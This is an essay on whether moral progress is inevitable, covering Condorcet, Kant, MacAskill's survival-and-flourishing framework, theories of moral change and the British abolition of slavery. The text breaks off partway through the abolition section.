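# Is moral progress inevitable? Markets, evolution and deliberate effort in the long-run future

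## What does it mean to call moral progress inevitable?

Moral progress is improvement in what people believe about right and wrong, in how they act, or in how their institutions treat those they affect. The abolition of slavery and votes for women are the usual examples. Scholars disagree about what caused such changes, and more sharply about whether improvement will continue on its own. One old and popular view is that reason, trade or technology pushes humanity towards a good future, so people mainly have to survive long enough to reach it. An opposing view is that competition favours whatever spreads fastest, which may be something almost nobody wants and may involve a great deal of suffering. Others think that no built-in tendency is strong enough to rely on, and that the outcome depends on what people deliberately do.

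Belief, conduct and institutions can change separately. Most citizens may come to think forced labour wrong decades before parliament bans it, and employers may keep using it for decades after the ban. In the 1790s, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet already distinguished the rights that the law grants citizens from the rights they really enjoy. In *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he blamed the gap between them for the fall of liberty in the ancient republics.

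*Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), gives the usual terms for a related distinction. "Narrow" moral progress is a change in moral attitudes, while "wide" moral progress also includes improvements in how well people's lives go, such as falling child mortality, which need not come from changed attitudes. Vaccines, for example, can save children in a society whose views about slavery or women have not changed. Someone who expects technology to deliver a good future is usually thinking of wide progress.

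A claim of moral progress is only a comparison, so someone can call women's suffrage an improvement and still think that present inequalities between men and women are bad. The claim also doesn't require a ranking of every possible society. In *Is There Progress in Morality?*, the philosopher Dale Jamieson (2002) points out that a person who knows A is better than B can call the move from B to A progress without knowing how C compares with either. But he doubts that anyone would call a slight, brief improvement moral progress if the world was otherwise getting rapidly worse and could not have become so bad without that improvement.

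### Better by what standard?

Any claim of moral progress needs a standard, so some philosophical views make it hard to say that humanity has improved. Moral nihilists hold that nothing is good or bad, and moral sceptics hold that nobody can know what is good or bad. Extreme relativists tie moral truth to each individual, so for them any claim of progress holds only for the few people who share the speaker's outlook.

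Most people make moral judgements with some confidence, but they do not all make the same ones. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey cited by the Blog of the APA, 94% of respondents in Sweden and 7% in Nigeria said that society should accept homosexuality. A Swede who calls growing acceptance "obvious" progress is therefore expressing a view that is common in Sweden but not everywhere. One response is to say that the change counts as progress in some cultures and not in others, though whether gay Nigerians should be accepted would then depend on what most people around them think. The other is to argue that one side is mistaken and explain how it went wrong.

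The philosopher Nicholas Smyth makes an argument of that kind. Support for free choice, equal opportunity and tolerance tends to be higher where people have material security, schooling and good communication with their fellow citizens. These conditions also help people get mathematics and science right. Smyth argues that it would be strange if morality were the one subject people understood better when poor, uneducated and isolated. The argument is decent, but it depends on moral judgement being enough like scientific judgement for the same conditions to help with both, which is a large part of what the two sides dispute.

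A more basic question is what a moral claim is about. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on the long-run future, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, true whatever anyone thinks. Antirealism denies this. An antirealist can still worry that the future may go against her own values, or against the values she would hold after careful reflection. MacAskill suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can speak, roughly, of the preferences she would have after an ideal process of reflection.

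Neither position makes progress inevitable. People may fail to find moral facts even if they exist, or find them and not care. If there are none, people may still come to agree because they started with similar concerns. Moral convergence means that people with different starting views come to hold the same one. Whether this will happen is a question about human beings (or their successors), and a theory of what moral claims are about does not settle it.

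### Four different claims

"Moral progress is inevitable" can mean several things, and people slide between them without noticing.

- The direction is fixed: over the long run things get better, whatever the setbacks.
- The destination is fixed: history arrives at one particular condition, whatever the route.
- A good outcome is likely by default: the odds favour it even if nobody makes a special effort to bring it about.
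- A good outcome needs people who aim at it: without them it will not come, or will come only by luck.

A society can keep improving forever without ever becoming very good. Suppose a society achieves 5% of the value it could achieve, and each century it closes half the gap between its current level and 10%. It rises to 7.5%, then to 8.75%, and keeps improving forever without passing 10%. Conversely, a society that will eventually become very good might first get worse for a thousand years. Past improvement is therefore weak evidence of how good a society will eventually become.

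"Likely by default" is a weaker claim than "inevitable", since a 90% chance of a good outcome leaves a 10% chance of something else. A good outcome could be likely by default and still need people who aim at it, because every free and educated society might produce plenty of them. The claim that such people are needed does conflict with the view that self-interest, trade or competition would produce a good outcome without anyone acting from conscience.

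In this report, aiming at the good as such means wanting to do whatever is in fact best, and being ready to change course on learning what that is. Philosophers call this a "de dicto" motivation to do good. Compare a factory owner who puts guards on his machines because injured workers cost him money. The guards really do benefit his workers, but only as a by-product of his interest in profit. If hiring replacement workers became cheaper than maintaining the guards, he would lose his reason to keep them. An owner who cared about doing right would keep the guards, and might also discover that the dust in the workshop was doing more harm than the machines.

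The worry about by-products grows once competition determines which owners stay in business. A selection pressure is any condition under which some traits, practices or values spread because their holders survive, grow or copy themselves more. In biology the relevant quantity is fitness, which Jamieson, following the biologist Ernst Mayr, describes as an organism's relative ability to survive and pass its genes to the next generation. Goodness is not part of that definition, and Jamieson notes that people who choose to have fewer children often lower their fitness, however admirable their reasons. Businesses, armies and religions can also grow or die out depending on what they do. Selection may favor kindness and honesty where they help a group prosper, but it may also favor cruelty where that works better.

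The second essay of *Better Futures*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, compares the search for a very good future to a voyage to an uninhabited island. The voyage is more likely to succeed if the island is large and close. A large island means that many different futures would be nearly as good as the best, so nobody has to aim carefully. It also helps if the crew steers well, meaning that society converges on the right moral view and acts on it, or if the crew can send out small boats so that not everyone has to land. The boats stand for a minority who hold the right view and get most of what they want by bargaining with everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and mostly-great if it has at least half. This report uses "near-best" more loosely, for a future with most of the value that could be achieved.

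### From Condorcet to King

Condorcet wrote the classic statement of inevitable progress, *Progress of the Human Mind*, in 1793, while hiding from the revolutionary government in Paris. He claimed that progress would vary in speed but would "never be reversed", and that its only limit was the lifetime of the Earth. Yet even he made this conditional on there being no general cataclysm and no change that stripped humanity of its faculties and resources.

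Condorcet knew that progress had reversed before. Another translation of his book, *Sketch for an Historical Picture of the Advances of the Human Mind*, includes a chapter on Europe after the fall of Rome, in which learning collapses and "ferocity", corruption and treachery take its place. He thought this would not happen again. In his view, Greek learning had failed to spread because peoples lacked contact with one another, but by the 1790s the principles of the French constitution had travelled too far for tyrants and priests to suppress. He acknowledged that a new Tartar invasion might halt progress in Asia, but dismissed this threat by saying it could be shown to be impossible.

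Condorcet believed that humanity would progress in a fixed direction and reach some milestones along the way, including a time when the sun would shine only on free people with no master but their reason. It is less clear that he believed in a final state of perfection. Keith Michael Baker, who translated part of Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, often prefers "betterment" to "perfectibility", because "perfectibility" now suggests a finished perfection more strongly than the French word did.

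His forecasts show that a prediction of progress can be wrong about what counts as progress as well as about what will happen. He expected Europeans in Africa and Asia to change from robbers into benefactors, but by the end of the following century Europeans had conquered most of Africa. He also wrote calmly that European settlers would either civilise "savage nations" or cause them to disappear, counting as progress something that most readers today would call a catastrophe.

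German writers were already arguing over the same question. Moses Mendelssohn maintained in 1783 that individuals can improve but that humanity as a whole "continually fluctuates within fixed limits" (quoted in Merritt, *Mendelssohn and Kant on Human Progress*). Immanuel Kant disagreed. *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) starts from the premise that every creature's natural capacities are destined to develop fully. He argued that human reason needs many generations for this, and that rivalry drives the development. People want company but also want their own way, which he called "unsocial sociability". Vanity, greed and the love of power wake their talents and create conflicts that force them to live under law. Kant compared them to trees in a forest, which grow straight because each has to compete for the light. He thought states go through the same process,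 until war and the cost of armaments drive them into a league of nations.

This is an early and clear account of good as a by-product of selfishness. It relies on the premise that nature does nothing in vain, which few biologists would now accept. Kant recognised that without this premise, under blind chance, discord might just as well prepare "a hell of evils". He also thought rivalry was not enough. He wrote that Europeans were cultured and civilised but still a long way from being moral, and that becoming moral would take long work on educating citizens. He thought people's own intelligent action might also hasten the better age.

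Kant returned to the subject in 1798, asking whether the human race is constantly progressing. He set out three answers, which Merritt lists under Kant's own names: continual decline ("moral terrorism"), continual improvement ("eudaimonism"), and endless oscillation ("abderitism", after a Greek city with a reputation for foolishness). He argued that observation alone could not decide between them because human beings are free, so one can say what they ought to do but not what they will do. Palmquist notes in *The Philosopher as a "Secret Agent" for Peace* that Kant allowed an exception for a prophet who can know the future because he brings about the events he foretells.

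Even so, Kant wanted some evidence from experience, and he found it in the spectators of the French Revolution. In *The Contest of Faculties*, he observed that people with nothing to gain had openly sympathised with the revolutionaries, at some danger to themselves. He inferred that human beings have a moral disposition, and from this he predicted that the human race would keep improving. The evidence supports the disposition much better than the prediction. People who sympathise with justice can still lose to those who do not, and Kant himself allowed that the revolution might fail.

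In lectures in Berlin in the 1820s, G. W. F. Hegel described world history as progress in the consciousness of freedom. In his account, one person was free in the ancient East, some were in Greece and Rome, and people in the modern Christian world had come to understand that all are. He held that reason is realized in history through the passions of people pursuing quite different ends. Hegel comes closer than Condorcet to saying that history has a fixed destination and that nobody needs to aim at it.

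The familiar image of the moral universe as a long arc bending towards justice comes from Theodore Parker, a Unitarian minister and campaigner against slavery in Boston. In a sermon published in 1853, he admitted that he could see only a small part of the arc and could not calculate its curve, but said that his conscience told him it bent towards justice. Martin Luther King shortened the image and used it repeatedly, most famously in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1965, at the end of the march from Selma. King was confident about the direction but believed that a good outcome requires deliberate effort, though people often quote the line as a promise that justice will arrive by itself. In his letter from Birmingham jail, written two years before the Montgomery speech, he denied that progress rolls in "on wheels of inevitability" and credited it to tireless human effort.

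### Why the answer matters

Whether the future will be good by default affects what people who care about it should work on. MacAskill divides the problem into two factors. Survival is the probability of avoiding a future of almost no value, through extinction for example. Flourishing is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. If a future without survival counts as zero, then

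expected value = survival × flourishing.

If survival is 0.8 and flourishing is 0.1, to use invented numbers, humanity will probably survive but, if it does, can expect to achieve only a tenth of what it could. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain raises it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10. Doubling flourishing without changing the risk of extinction raises it to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Raising flourishing from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

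Suppose instead that the optimists are right and flourishing is 0.9. The expected value is then 0.72. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.90, while making flourishing perfect would raise it only to 0.80. So someone who believes that a good future follows more or less automatically from survival should put survival first, while someone who doubts this has reason to look hard at what happens afterwards. Estimates of the true value of flourishing vary enormously.

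Survival and flourishing are not fully independent. MacAskill, borrowing a point from the economist Philip Trammell, argues that a world that only just escapes extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated, so the futures saved by preventing a catastrophe may be worse than average. Flourishing can also fall below zero if the future contains more bad than good. If flourishing were −0.1, making survival certain would lower the expected value from −0.08 to −0.10, which is why the possibility of a future full of suffering matters so much to this debate.

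This arithmetic measures only scale, meaning how much would be gained if one factor rose, not how easily anyone could raise it. Doubling flourishing might be far harder than removing the remaining risk of extinction, or might be beyond anyone's power today. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his own emphasis on flourishing, so he claims only that improving flourishing and reducing extinction risk are of roughly comparable priority. How easily anyone could improve flourishing in the distant future depends partly on lock-in, an event after which a set of values or institutions persists for an extremely long time, because such efforts achieve little if later generations undo them.

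## What has driven moral change so far?

Whether moral progress will continue depends partly on what caused it. If women won the vote because people heard better arguments, more argument may bring more progress. If they won it because incomes rose, a long depression might put their rights at risk. Philosophers and social scientists have proposed four main causes: reasoning, security, economic modernisation, and social movements that try out new ways of living. All four can contribute to a single reform, but they give different grounds for optimism.

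### Reasoning that widens concern

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that reasoning tends to extend people's moral concern beyond the groups they are first loyal to. People who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and appealing to their own interests won't persuade anyone else, so they look for reasons that a disinterested listener could accept. Someone who does this has conceded that his own interests count for no more than his neighbour's. He can then ask why people in the next village should count for less, and ask the same about foreigners and animals. If he finds no good answer, he has a reason to include them too. As Frauke Albersmeier explains in *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022), Singer thinks moral progress consists mainly in recognising more beings as worthy of moral consideration.

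In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Hanno Sauer retells a wartime case that the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar use to illustrate this kind of reasoning. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, came to a family home in a village. The mother agreed to shelter him after she realised that he was not essentially different from her own son.

Consistency alone did not settle what she should do, since she could also have treated the two young men alike by caring less about her son. A man who helps only his own tribe does not contradict himself if he believes that tribal membership matters morally. The American philosopher Michael Huemer, who firmly believes in moral progress, agrees that logic cannot supply the premise that outsiders matter equally.

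Reasons can also have effects that the people giving them did not intend. Opponents of votes for women often said that keeping women out of politics protected them. Some may have said this only as an excuse, but Sauer notes that such an excuse becomes awkward once everyone can see that women without political rights are easier to abuse.

If reasoning is the main driver, progress can continue as long as people are free to argue and still have unjustified exclusions to question. But people don't always act on their conclusions, and they can become consistent by treating everyone worse.

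### Security and wealth

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell ask how a species that evolved in small, competing groups came to care about strangers. They argue that evolution left human morality flexible. When disease, hunger or hostile neighbours threaten people, generosity to outsiders is dangerous, so they tend to keep their concern for their own group, but a more inclusive morality becomes possible once they are safe and well fed. Sauer adds a feedback loop in which tolerant people cooperate with more partners, become richer and safer as a result, and then find tolerance even easier.

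Rafael Ruiz de Lira (2024), in *Moral Progress*, reports that average income has risen from about $3 to $30 a day over the last 250 years, and he dates the spread of human rights, democracy and women's suffrage to the same period. On its own, this timing is weak evidence that economic growth drove moral change, because schooling, cities, newspapers and much else also grew during those years.

Reversals are a better test, since the theory implies that concern should shrink when security does. In Germany the Nazi party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions out of work. Historians still argue over how much of that rise the Depression explains, and other countries went through the same slump and stayed democratic. Buchanan and Powell can account for some of this variation, because they think imagined threats shrink people's concern as effectively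 as real ones, so a skilful demagogue can produce the same effect in a country that is in no danger.

On this view moral progress is reversible and lasts only while people feel safe. Even then it may stop early, because safety allows people to care about strangers or animals but doesn't make them care. Sauer complains that Buchanan and Powell say much more about why the circle of concern shrinks than about why it grows.

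### Modernisation and the World Values Survey

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel give a fuller account of how growth changes values. Industry brings specialised jobs, schooling and higher incomes. Workers spend less time obeying commands and more time bargaining. People who no longer worry about their next meal start to care more about choosing how to live, and educated people with money and time can organise to demand that choice. Rulers eventually find it hard to refuse them civil liberties, equality between the sexes and responsive government.

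Much of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which Inglehart helped to found. Every few years, researchers put a common questionnaire to a national sample in each country. The project has covered over 120 countries, with almost 90% of the world's population, since 1981, according to the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies (*World Values Survey*). The European University Institute's data guide, also titled *World Values Survey*, puts the number at over 90 countries. Seven waves are complete, and the eighth began in January 2024 and is due to run through 2026. The European Values Study (2023), a sister project, has agreed to collect the European data jointly in 2026.

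Inglehart and Welzel summarise the survey answers on two scales. One runs from "traditional" values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, to "secular-rational" ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put physical and economic security first, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance of minorities and a wish to take part in politics. They find that industrialising societies generally move towards secular-rational values, and that societies with economies based on services and knowledge move towards self-expression values.

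The survey covers about forty years of a change that Inglehart and Welzel trace over two centuries, so they infer the rest by comparing rich countries with poor ones. That comparison works only if poor countries are following the path the rich ones took. According to CORS's *European Values Study*, a summary by a Swedish research centre, cultural change in Europe seems to depend on economic development and each country's history. Growth therefore pushes values in roughly the same direction, but countries may still end up in different places.

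Household machines are a common example of how modernisation can drive moral change. The economist Jeremy Greenwood and his colleagues called washing machines and similar appliances "engines of liberation" because they freed women from hours of housework. Sauer says that women's entry into politics and paid work closely followed the spread of these machines. The link with paid work is more plausible than the link with politics, since women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893, before electric washing machines were on sale.

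Economic change has not always favoured equality. The historian Ian Morris argues that societies tend to adopt values that suit the way they get their energy. Foragers value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers accept much more hierarchy, and people in fossil-fuel societies dislike both hierarchy and violence. If Morris is right, the move from foraging to farming made people more willing to accept kings and masters, and it took another economic revolution, about ten thousand years later, to reverse this. Modernisation theory therefore gives us reason to expect further liberalisation in countries that are still growing richer, but it does not show what will happen when a new kind of economy arrives.

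### Movements and experiments in living

Even if growth gives people the means to demand their rights, someone still has to demand them. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher treats morality as a set of rules that people devised to keep their groups together despite their limited altruism. He thinks morality progresses when the rules serve this purpose better. A rule that leaves part of the group badly off causes friction, which gives other members a reason to change it, especially if those who suffer from it organise.

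Besides applying pressure, protest shows outsiders how many people support a cause and how much they will risk for it. It can also expose a shared mistake about what other people think. Foot-binding and female genital cutting persisted partly because parents who disliked the practice believed their neighbours expected it. When such parents discover one another, a custom can collapse quickly.

Even people who sympathise with a demand may fear the consequences of granting it, and a working example can ease that fear in a way that argument can't. Buchanan and Powell recall predictions that interracial marriage would lead to social chaos and that same-sex marriage would damage marriage itself. Once some places had allowed these marriages, people elsewhere could see that neither prediction had come true.

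Sauer's best historical case of such copying is the law of Magdeburg, a trading town on the Elbe. The Holy Roman emperor granted its merchants privileges in about 975. Other communities had begun to copy its laws by 1038, and more than 80 cities did so over the next few centuries. Under the older codes a man could be liable for a murder his son had committed, but Magdeburg punished only the murderer. This was fairer, and probably also a better deterrent, because a killer could no longer shift part of the penalty onto his relatives.

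Sauer infers from cases like this that cultural evolution is biased towards moral improvement. People deliberately copy, or move to, societies that treat them well, so good treatment helps a society's rules to spread. He doesn't think this guarantees moral progress. He expects progress to come in bursts that start slowly, speed up and level off, after which a society may start another burst or decline.

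Magdeburg's law was both fairer and more efficient, so we can't tell from this case whether fairness or efficiency would have prevailed if they had conflicted. Sauer's mechanism also gives weight only to people who can copy a law or leave a place. Merchants could choose a town with better laws, but a serf on a nearby estate usually could not.

### From past gains to future ones

All four accounts assume that morality has improved, but people today judge that improvement by values that the same history produced. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the *Better Futures* series, calls it trivial that values have moved towards modern values.

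Random changes in values can look like moral progress in hindsight. If a society's values are a point on a line that moves one step left or right at random in each generation, the average squared distance between today's values and those of *n* generations ago is *n*. Older values therefore tend to be further from today's, and someone who treats her own values as correct will look back and see a fairly steady approach to the truth.

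Sauer replies that the same worry would apply to science, which people also judge by present standards. He adds that societies lived under their old rules, judged them inadequate by standards they already held, and changed them. This answer is good where people who knew both sets of rules preferred the new ones, but weaker where a conqueror imposed the change or the older generation died still disagreeing.

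People can also overlook losses when they look back on moral change. Forethought considers how the last two centuries might look to a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing. If American women had kept having at least four children each, on average, the United States would have over a billion people today. A total utilitarian may well see the absence of those extra people as an enormous loss, and may also count the growth of prisons and factory farms as losses. Few people share this view of population, but people with other moral views could list other losses.

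Even if the gains are real, whether they will continue depends on why they happened. Forethought offers three explanations that give little reason to expect further gains. One is that liberal values spread in a single wave, and that other values could easily have spread instead. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be far more authoritarian. Sauer disputes this, pointing out that similar cultural differences arose within China. He thinks a freer and more individualistic society was bound to appear somewhere and to do well once it did. It is hard to say who is right, because there has been only one industrial revolution to study.

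Another explanation is that liberal values suit industrial and post-industrial economies, which need educated people who can work with strangers. This explanation fits the survey evidence best. It implies that liberalisation should continue in countries that have yet to grow rich, which supports the optimists' case, though Forethought omits this point. But liberal values could stop suiting the economy if machines did nearly all the work and employers no longer needed educated people.

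Forethought's remaining explanation is pressure to conform. The Mormon church regarded polygamy as a religious practice until the US government put intense pressure on it to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy, so what began as outward conformity has become sincere belief. Many undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which at least suggests that they feel similar pressure. Such pressure spreads whatever the powerful believe, and would still do so if their beliefs became worse.

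Even a driver that has produced moral progress may be unable to produce the progress that remains. Women, workers and racial minorities won much of what they have by striking, marching and persuading. Forethought observes that chickens cannot do any of this. Neither can people who do not exist yet, though on many views it matters a great deal whether they come to exist and how their lives go. A digital mind, one that runs on a computer, might be able to speak, but its makers could design it to enjoy servitude and never protest, even if that servitude is wrong.

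Buchanan and Powell raise a similar objection to theories like Kitcher's, which tie progress to smoother cooperation. Infants and severely disabled people can't threaten to stop cooperating, yet many societies now recognise their moral standing. Sauer answers that their relatives love them and will campaign for them. That is plausible for a disabled child, but chickens have no human relatives to campaign for them, and digital minds might have no relatives at all. Progress for them would have to come from people who campaign for beings quite unlike themselves, so it would depend more on Singer's kind of reasoning than past progress did.

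### Is agreement a sign of truth?

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), Huemer argues that humanity is becoming more liberal because liberalism is objectively correct. By liberalism he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Attitudes to slavery, war, torture and women's suffrage have all moved in this direction over centuries, in nearly every society. Huemer insists that this is "not a random walk", as Olof Leffler recounts in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress* (2023). He has a point against the simple model above, because random drift can make one society's past seem to approach its present but doesn't explain why many societies would drift to the same place.

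Huemer also explains how truth could have this effect. He believes that people can know some moral truths by rational intuition, much as they know mathematical truths, although bias and upbringing often get in the way. In his account, a few people understand morality slightly better than their contemporaries, and these reformers tend to reach positions of influence. They can't persuade people to accept a wildly unfamiliar view, but they can shift opinion slightly. The next generation grows up with the improved view, and its own reformers build on it.

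Worldwide agreement on liberal values is weaker evidence that liberalism is objectively true if the agreement was likely anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such agreement had an 80% chance of arising if liberalism is objectively true and a 20% chance if it is not. The agreement should then multiply the odds in favour of objective truth by four. But if wealth and outside pressure gave it a 70% chance of arising even if liberalism is not objectively true, the multiplier falls to 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14. Agreement is also weaker evidence when societies did not reach it independently. For example, Japan hardly arrived at democracy independently, since American occupation officials drafted its constitution after the war.

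Several critics argue that ordinary causes explain the trend at least as well. Jeroen Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, concludes that the historical record fits antirealism better than Huemer's realism. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues more generally that views can converge for reasons unrelated to rational debate, so a realist must separately show that people came to agree for the right reasons. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that the effects of rising wealth fit the data much better than a slow discovery of moral truth. The post also expresses doubt that opinions vary less today than they did thousands of years ago. If they don't, moral views have changed without converging.

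Leffler turns the critics' case into a dilemma. Upbringing, group loyalty, bias and other unreliable influences have shaped people's moral views. If these influences have no connection with the moral facts, people would need extraordinary luck to end up with true beliefs. If there is a connection, Huemer must explain it, which is difficult because he holds that moral facts cause nothing. Trade and contact between countries could explain growing peacefulness without any moral facts. Leffler accepts that moral progress has happened, and argues only against the view that moral facts cause nothing and that people know them by intuition.

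Sauer rejects the argument because he thinks people everywhere have always shared the same basic values and that most of their quarrels are about facts or priorities, so there was never any deep disagreement for moral truth to resolve. He also argues that realism should lead us to expect more disagreement than we find, since in physics a few experts hold views that most people do not share or even understand. But his claim about shared values is hard to test. The gap between Swedish and Nigerian views of homosexuality looks like a moral disagreement, and Sauer would have to show that it has another source.

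Huemer's account gives a reason to expect further progress, because people who can see moral truths should go on finding new ones. But that progress still depends on reformers being more rational than most people and gaining influence over them. Both conditions may have held in some parliaments and churches in the past two centuries. If institutions began to reward obedience or aggression instead, reformers would not regain their influence just because liberalism is true.

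## Would slavery have been abolished without the abolitionists?

Historians have studied the end of legal slavery more closely than almost any other moral change, so it is the best available test of whether such changes were bound to happen. Slavery was normal for most of recorded history. Greeks, Romans, Vikings, West African kingdoms and Chinese dynasties all practised it, and nobody organised a movement to end it everywhere until the late eighteenth century. Today no country's law permits it. This is a strong precedent for optimists about moral progress if growing wealth or better reasoning made abolition unavoidable, but a much weaker one if abolition depended on a few campaigners in one country at one moment.

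### Britain against the slave trade

In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to abolish the slave trade. They did not campaign against slavery itself, hoping that it would dwindle once planters could no longer buy captives from Africa. Within a few years they and their allies had spread pamphlets and petitions across the country and started a boycott of slave-grown sugar. In 1789 a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the trade even though they expected to lose sales in Africa. The French Revolution then made reform look dangerous, and Parliament rejected several motions before it banned the trade in 1807.

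Slavery in the colonies did not dwindle, so campaigners turned to emancipation. About a fifth of British men over 15 signed petitions for it in 1833, and Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act that August. The act began to free more than 800,000 people, though most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. The government paid the slave owners £20 million, about 5% of GDP, and paid the enslaved nothing. It borrowed most of the money, and taxpayers finished repaying the debt in 2015.

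Britain also spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave ships. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises a study of this effort by economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. Naval patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, and around 1850 the patrols used more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. Traders still carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. The trade collapsed only when the buyers' governments, under British pressure, enforced bans on importing slaves, in Brazil in 1850 and in Cuba in 1867.

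### Was slavery dying anyway?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that economics explained both the rise and the fall of British slavery. In his account, profits from slavery helped to pay for the Industrial Revolution, but then the West Indian colonies declined, and industrialists who wanted free trade no longer needed the old system. Williams was challenging a flattering national story, told by historians such as the Victorian W. E. H. Lecky, who had counted England's crusade against slavery among the "three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations.

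Drescher (1977) argued in *Econocide* that British slavery was at the height of its potential, and that public protest forced the government to damage the country's economy. If Williams was right, the slave economy should instead have been shrinking before 1807, and Britain should have lost little by giving it up. The trade figures support Drescher. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52% of the captives, and in 1805–06 British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar, and both shares were rising. By 1850 Britain's share of sugar production had fallen to 15%, because planters elsewhere had kept buying Africans.

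Most historians no longer think that economic decline caused abolition. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books judged that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis, but suggested that older, struggling colonies such as Barbados may have shaped how the public saw slavery more than the rich new ones did. People can act on a belief in decline even if it is false. Support for Williams has also revived among American historians of capitalism, as *Slavery and British Industrialisation* recounts. But profits from slavery could have helped build factories whether or not slavery later ended for economic reasons.

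How much did Britain give up? Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that suppressing the trade cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, as well as about 5,000 British lives. They call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. The government itself spent much less than that figure suggests. Patrols, diplomacy and legal work cost 0.05% of national income a year, and compensation to slave owners cost 0.09% when spread over the sixty years. Most of the rest is business that Britons lost, including 0.55% for the slave trade and its supplies and 0.54% for exports to the West Indies. (The listed items actually add up to 1.95%. The gap equals the figure for lost exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have left those out of the total to avoid counting some trade twice.)

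The estimate therefore assumes that the slave economy would have kept thriving. Someone who agrees with Williams would reject most of the estimate, so it is not independent evidence against him. The direct spending, 0.14% a year, is less than the 0.33% of national income that rich countries gave in development aid between 1975 and 1996.

It was still a lot to ask of a country whose public debt was more than twice its national income. Contemporaries expected the 1833 payment alone to require a 4% rise in taxes for ten years. From 1835 to 1846, British consumers also paid at least £5 million a year extra for sugar because Parliament protected colonial producers from cheaper slave-grown imports. Parliament then equalised the duties, so there was a limit to what Britons would pay.

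### Factories and consciences

Even if slavery was profitable, it would be a striking coincidence if a mass antislavery movement had appeared for unrelated reasons in the first country to industrialise. The historian David Brion Davis linked antislavery to industrialisation through class interest. Employers who condemned slavery could think of wage labour as freedom, however harsh their own factories were, possibly without noticing how well this view suited them.

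Thomas Haskell disagreed with Davis, arguing in an essay in Bender, Ashworth and colleagues' *The Antislavery Debate* that class interest could not explain why abolitionism began or why it became effective. The Berkley Center's *Adam Rothman’s Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar* summarizes his view that "market relations" gave people new tools and a new imagination for responding to suffering. A merchant has to keep promises to strangers and think about what his orders will cause months later and an ocean away. Someone with these habits can see that buying sugar helps to sustain slavery in Jamaica, and that refusing to buy it might help to end it. Without these habits, he might pity the slaves but feel no more responsible for them than for the victims of an earthquake.

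This explains the sugar boycott well, but it implies that antislavery movements should have been strong wherever long-distance trade was well developed. The Dutch had traded across the world for two centuries, yet they produced no comparable movement and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. People also used the skills they learned from long-distance trade to run slave ships.

In a working paper, *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) tested the link between industry and antislavery by matching about 12,000 antislavery petitions from 1788 to 1833 to the parishes they came from. Industrial parishes might have been unusual in other ways, so Figueroa and Fouka predicted industrial growth from coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills, which long predated the campaign against slavery. Parishes with more industry sent more petitions.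 Manufacturers were the largest group of signatories on Manchester's 1806 petition, and they signed earlier than merchants or attorneys.

MPs' behaviour in Parliament helps to explain why. Only one manufacturer MP had links to plantations, compared with 30% of MPs with merchant interests, so manufacturers had little to lose. But titled MPs also had few such links (7%), and titled MPs were, if anything, less favourable to abolition than other members. Manufacturers also talked more about harm and fairness, even in debates on other subjects. MPs' positions on free trade did little to explain their votes, which is evidence against Williams's argument.

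People who think abolition was inevitable can make a better argument from this evidence than from economic decline. Industry enriched a class of people who owned few slaves and resented aristocratic privilege, and that class was going to keep growing. But its interests happened not to conflict with abolition. Lancashire's mills ran largely on cotton picked by enslaved Americans, and freeing the slaves in Jamaica didn't affect that supply. If the cotton had come from British colonies, more manufacturers might have voted with the planters.

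### The accidents behind the campaign

The growth of industry doesn't explain why the campaign began in 1787, which is the question the historian Christopher Leslie Brown asks in *Moral Capital* (2006). By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons already thought slavery was wrong, but hardly any did anything about it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown compares them to people today who know that farm animals suffer but eat meat anyway.

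He argues that the American Revolution turned this private discomfort into a political issue. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters. After the war many Britons wanted to reform what was left of their empire. Independence had also removed from the empire a large group of slaveholders who would have fought any interference from London.

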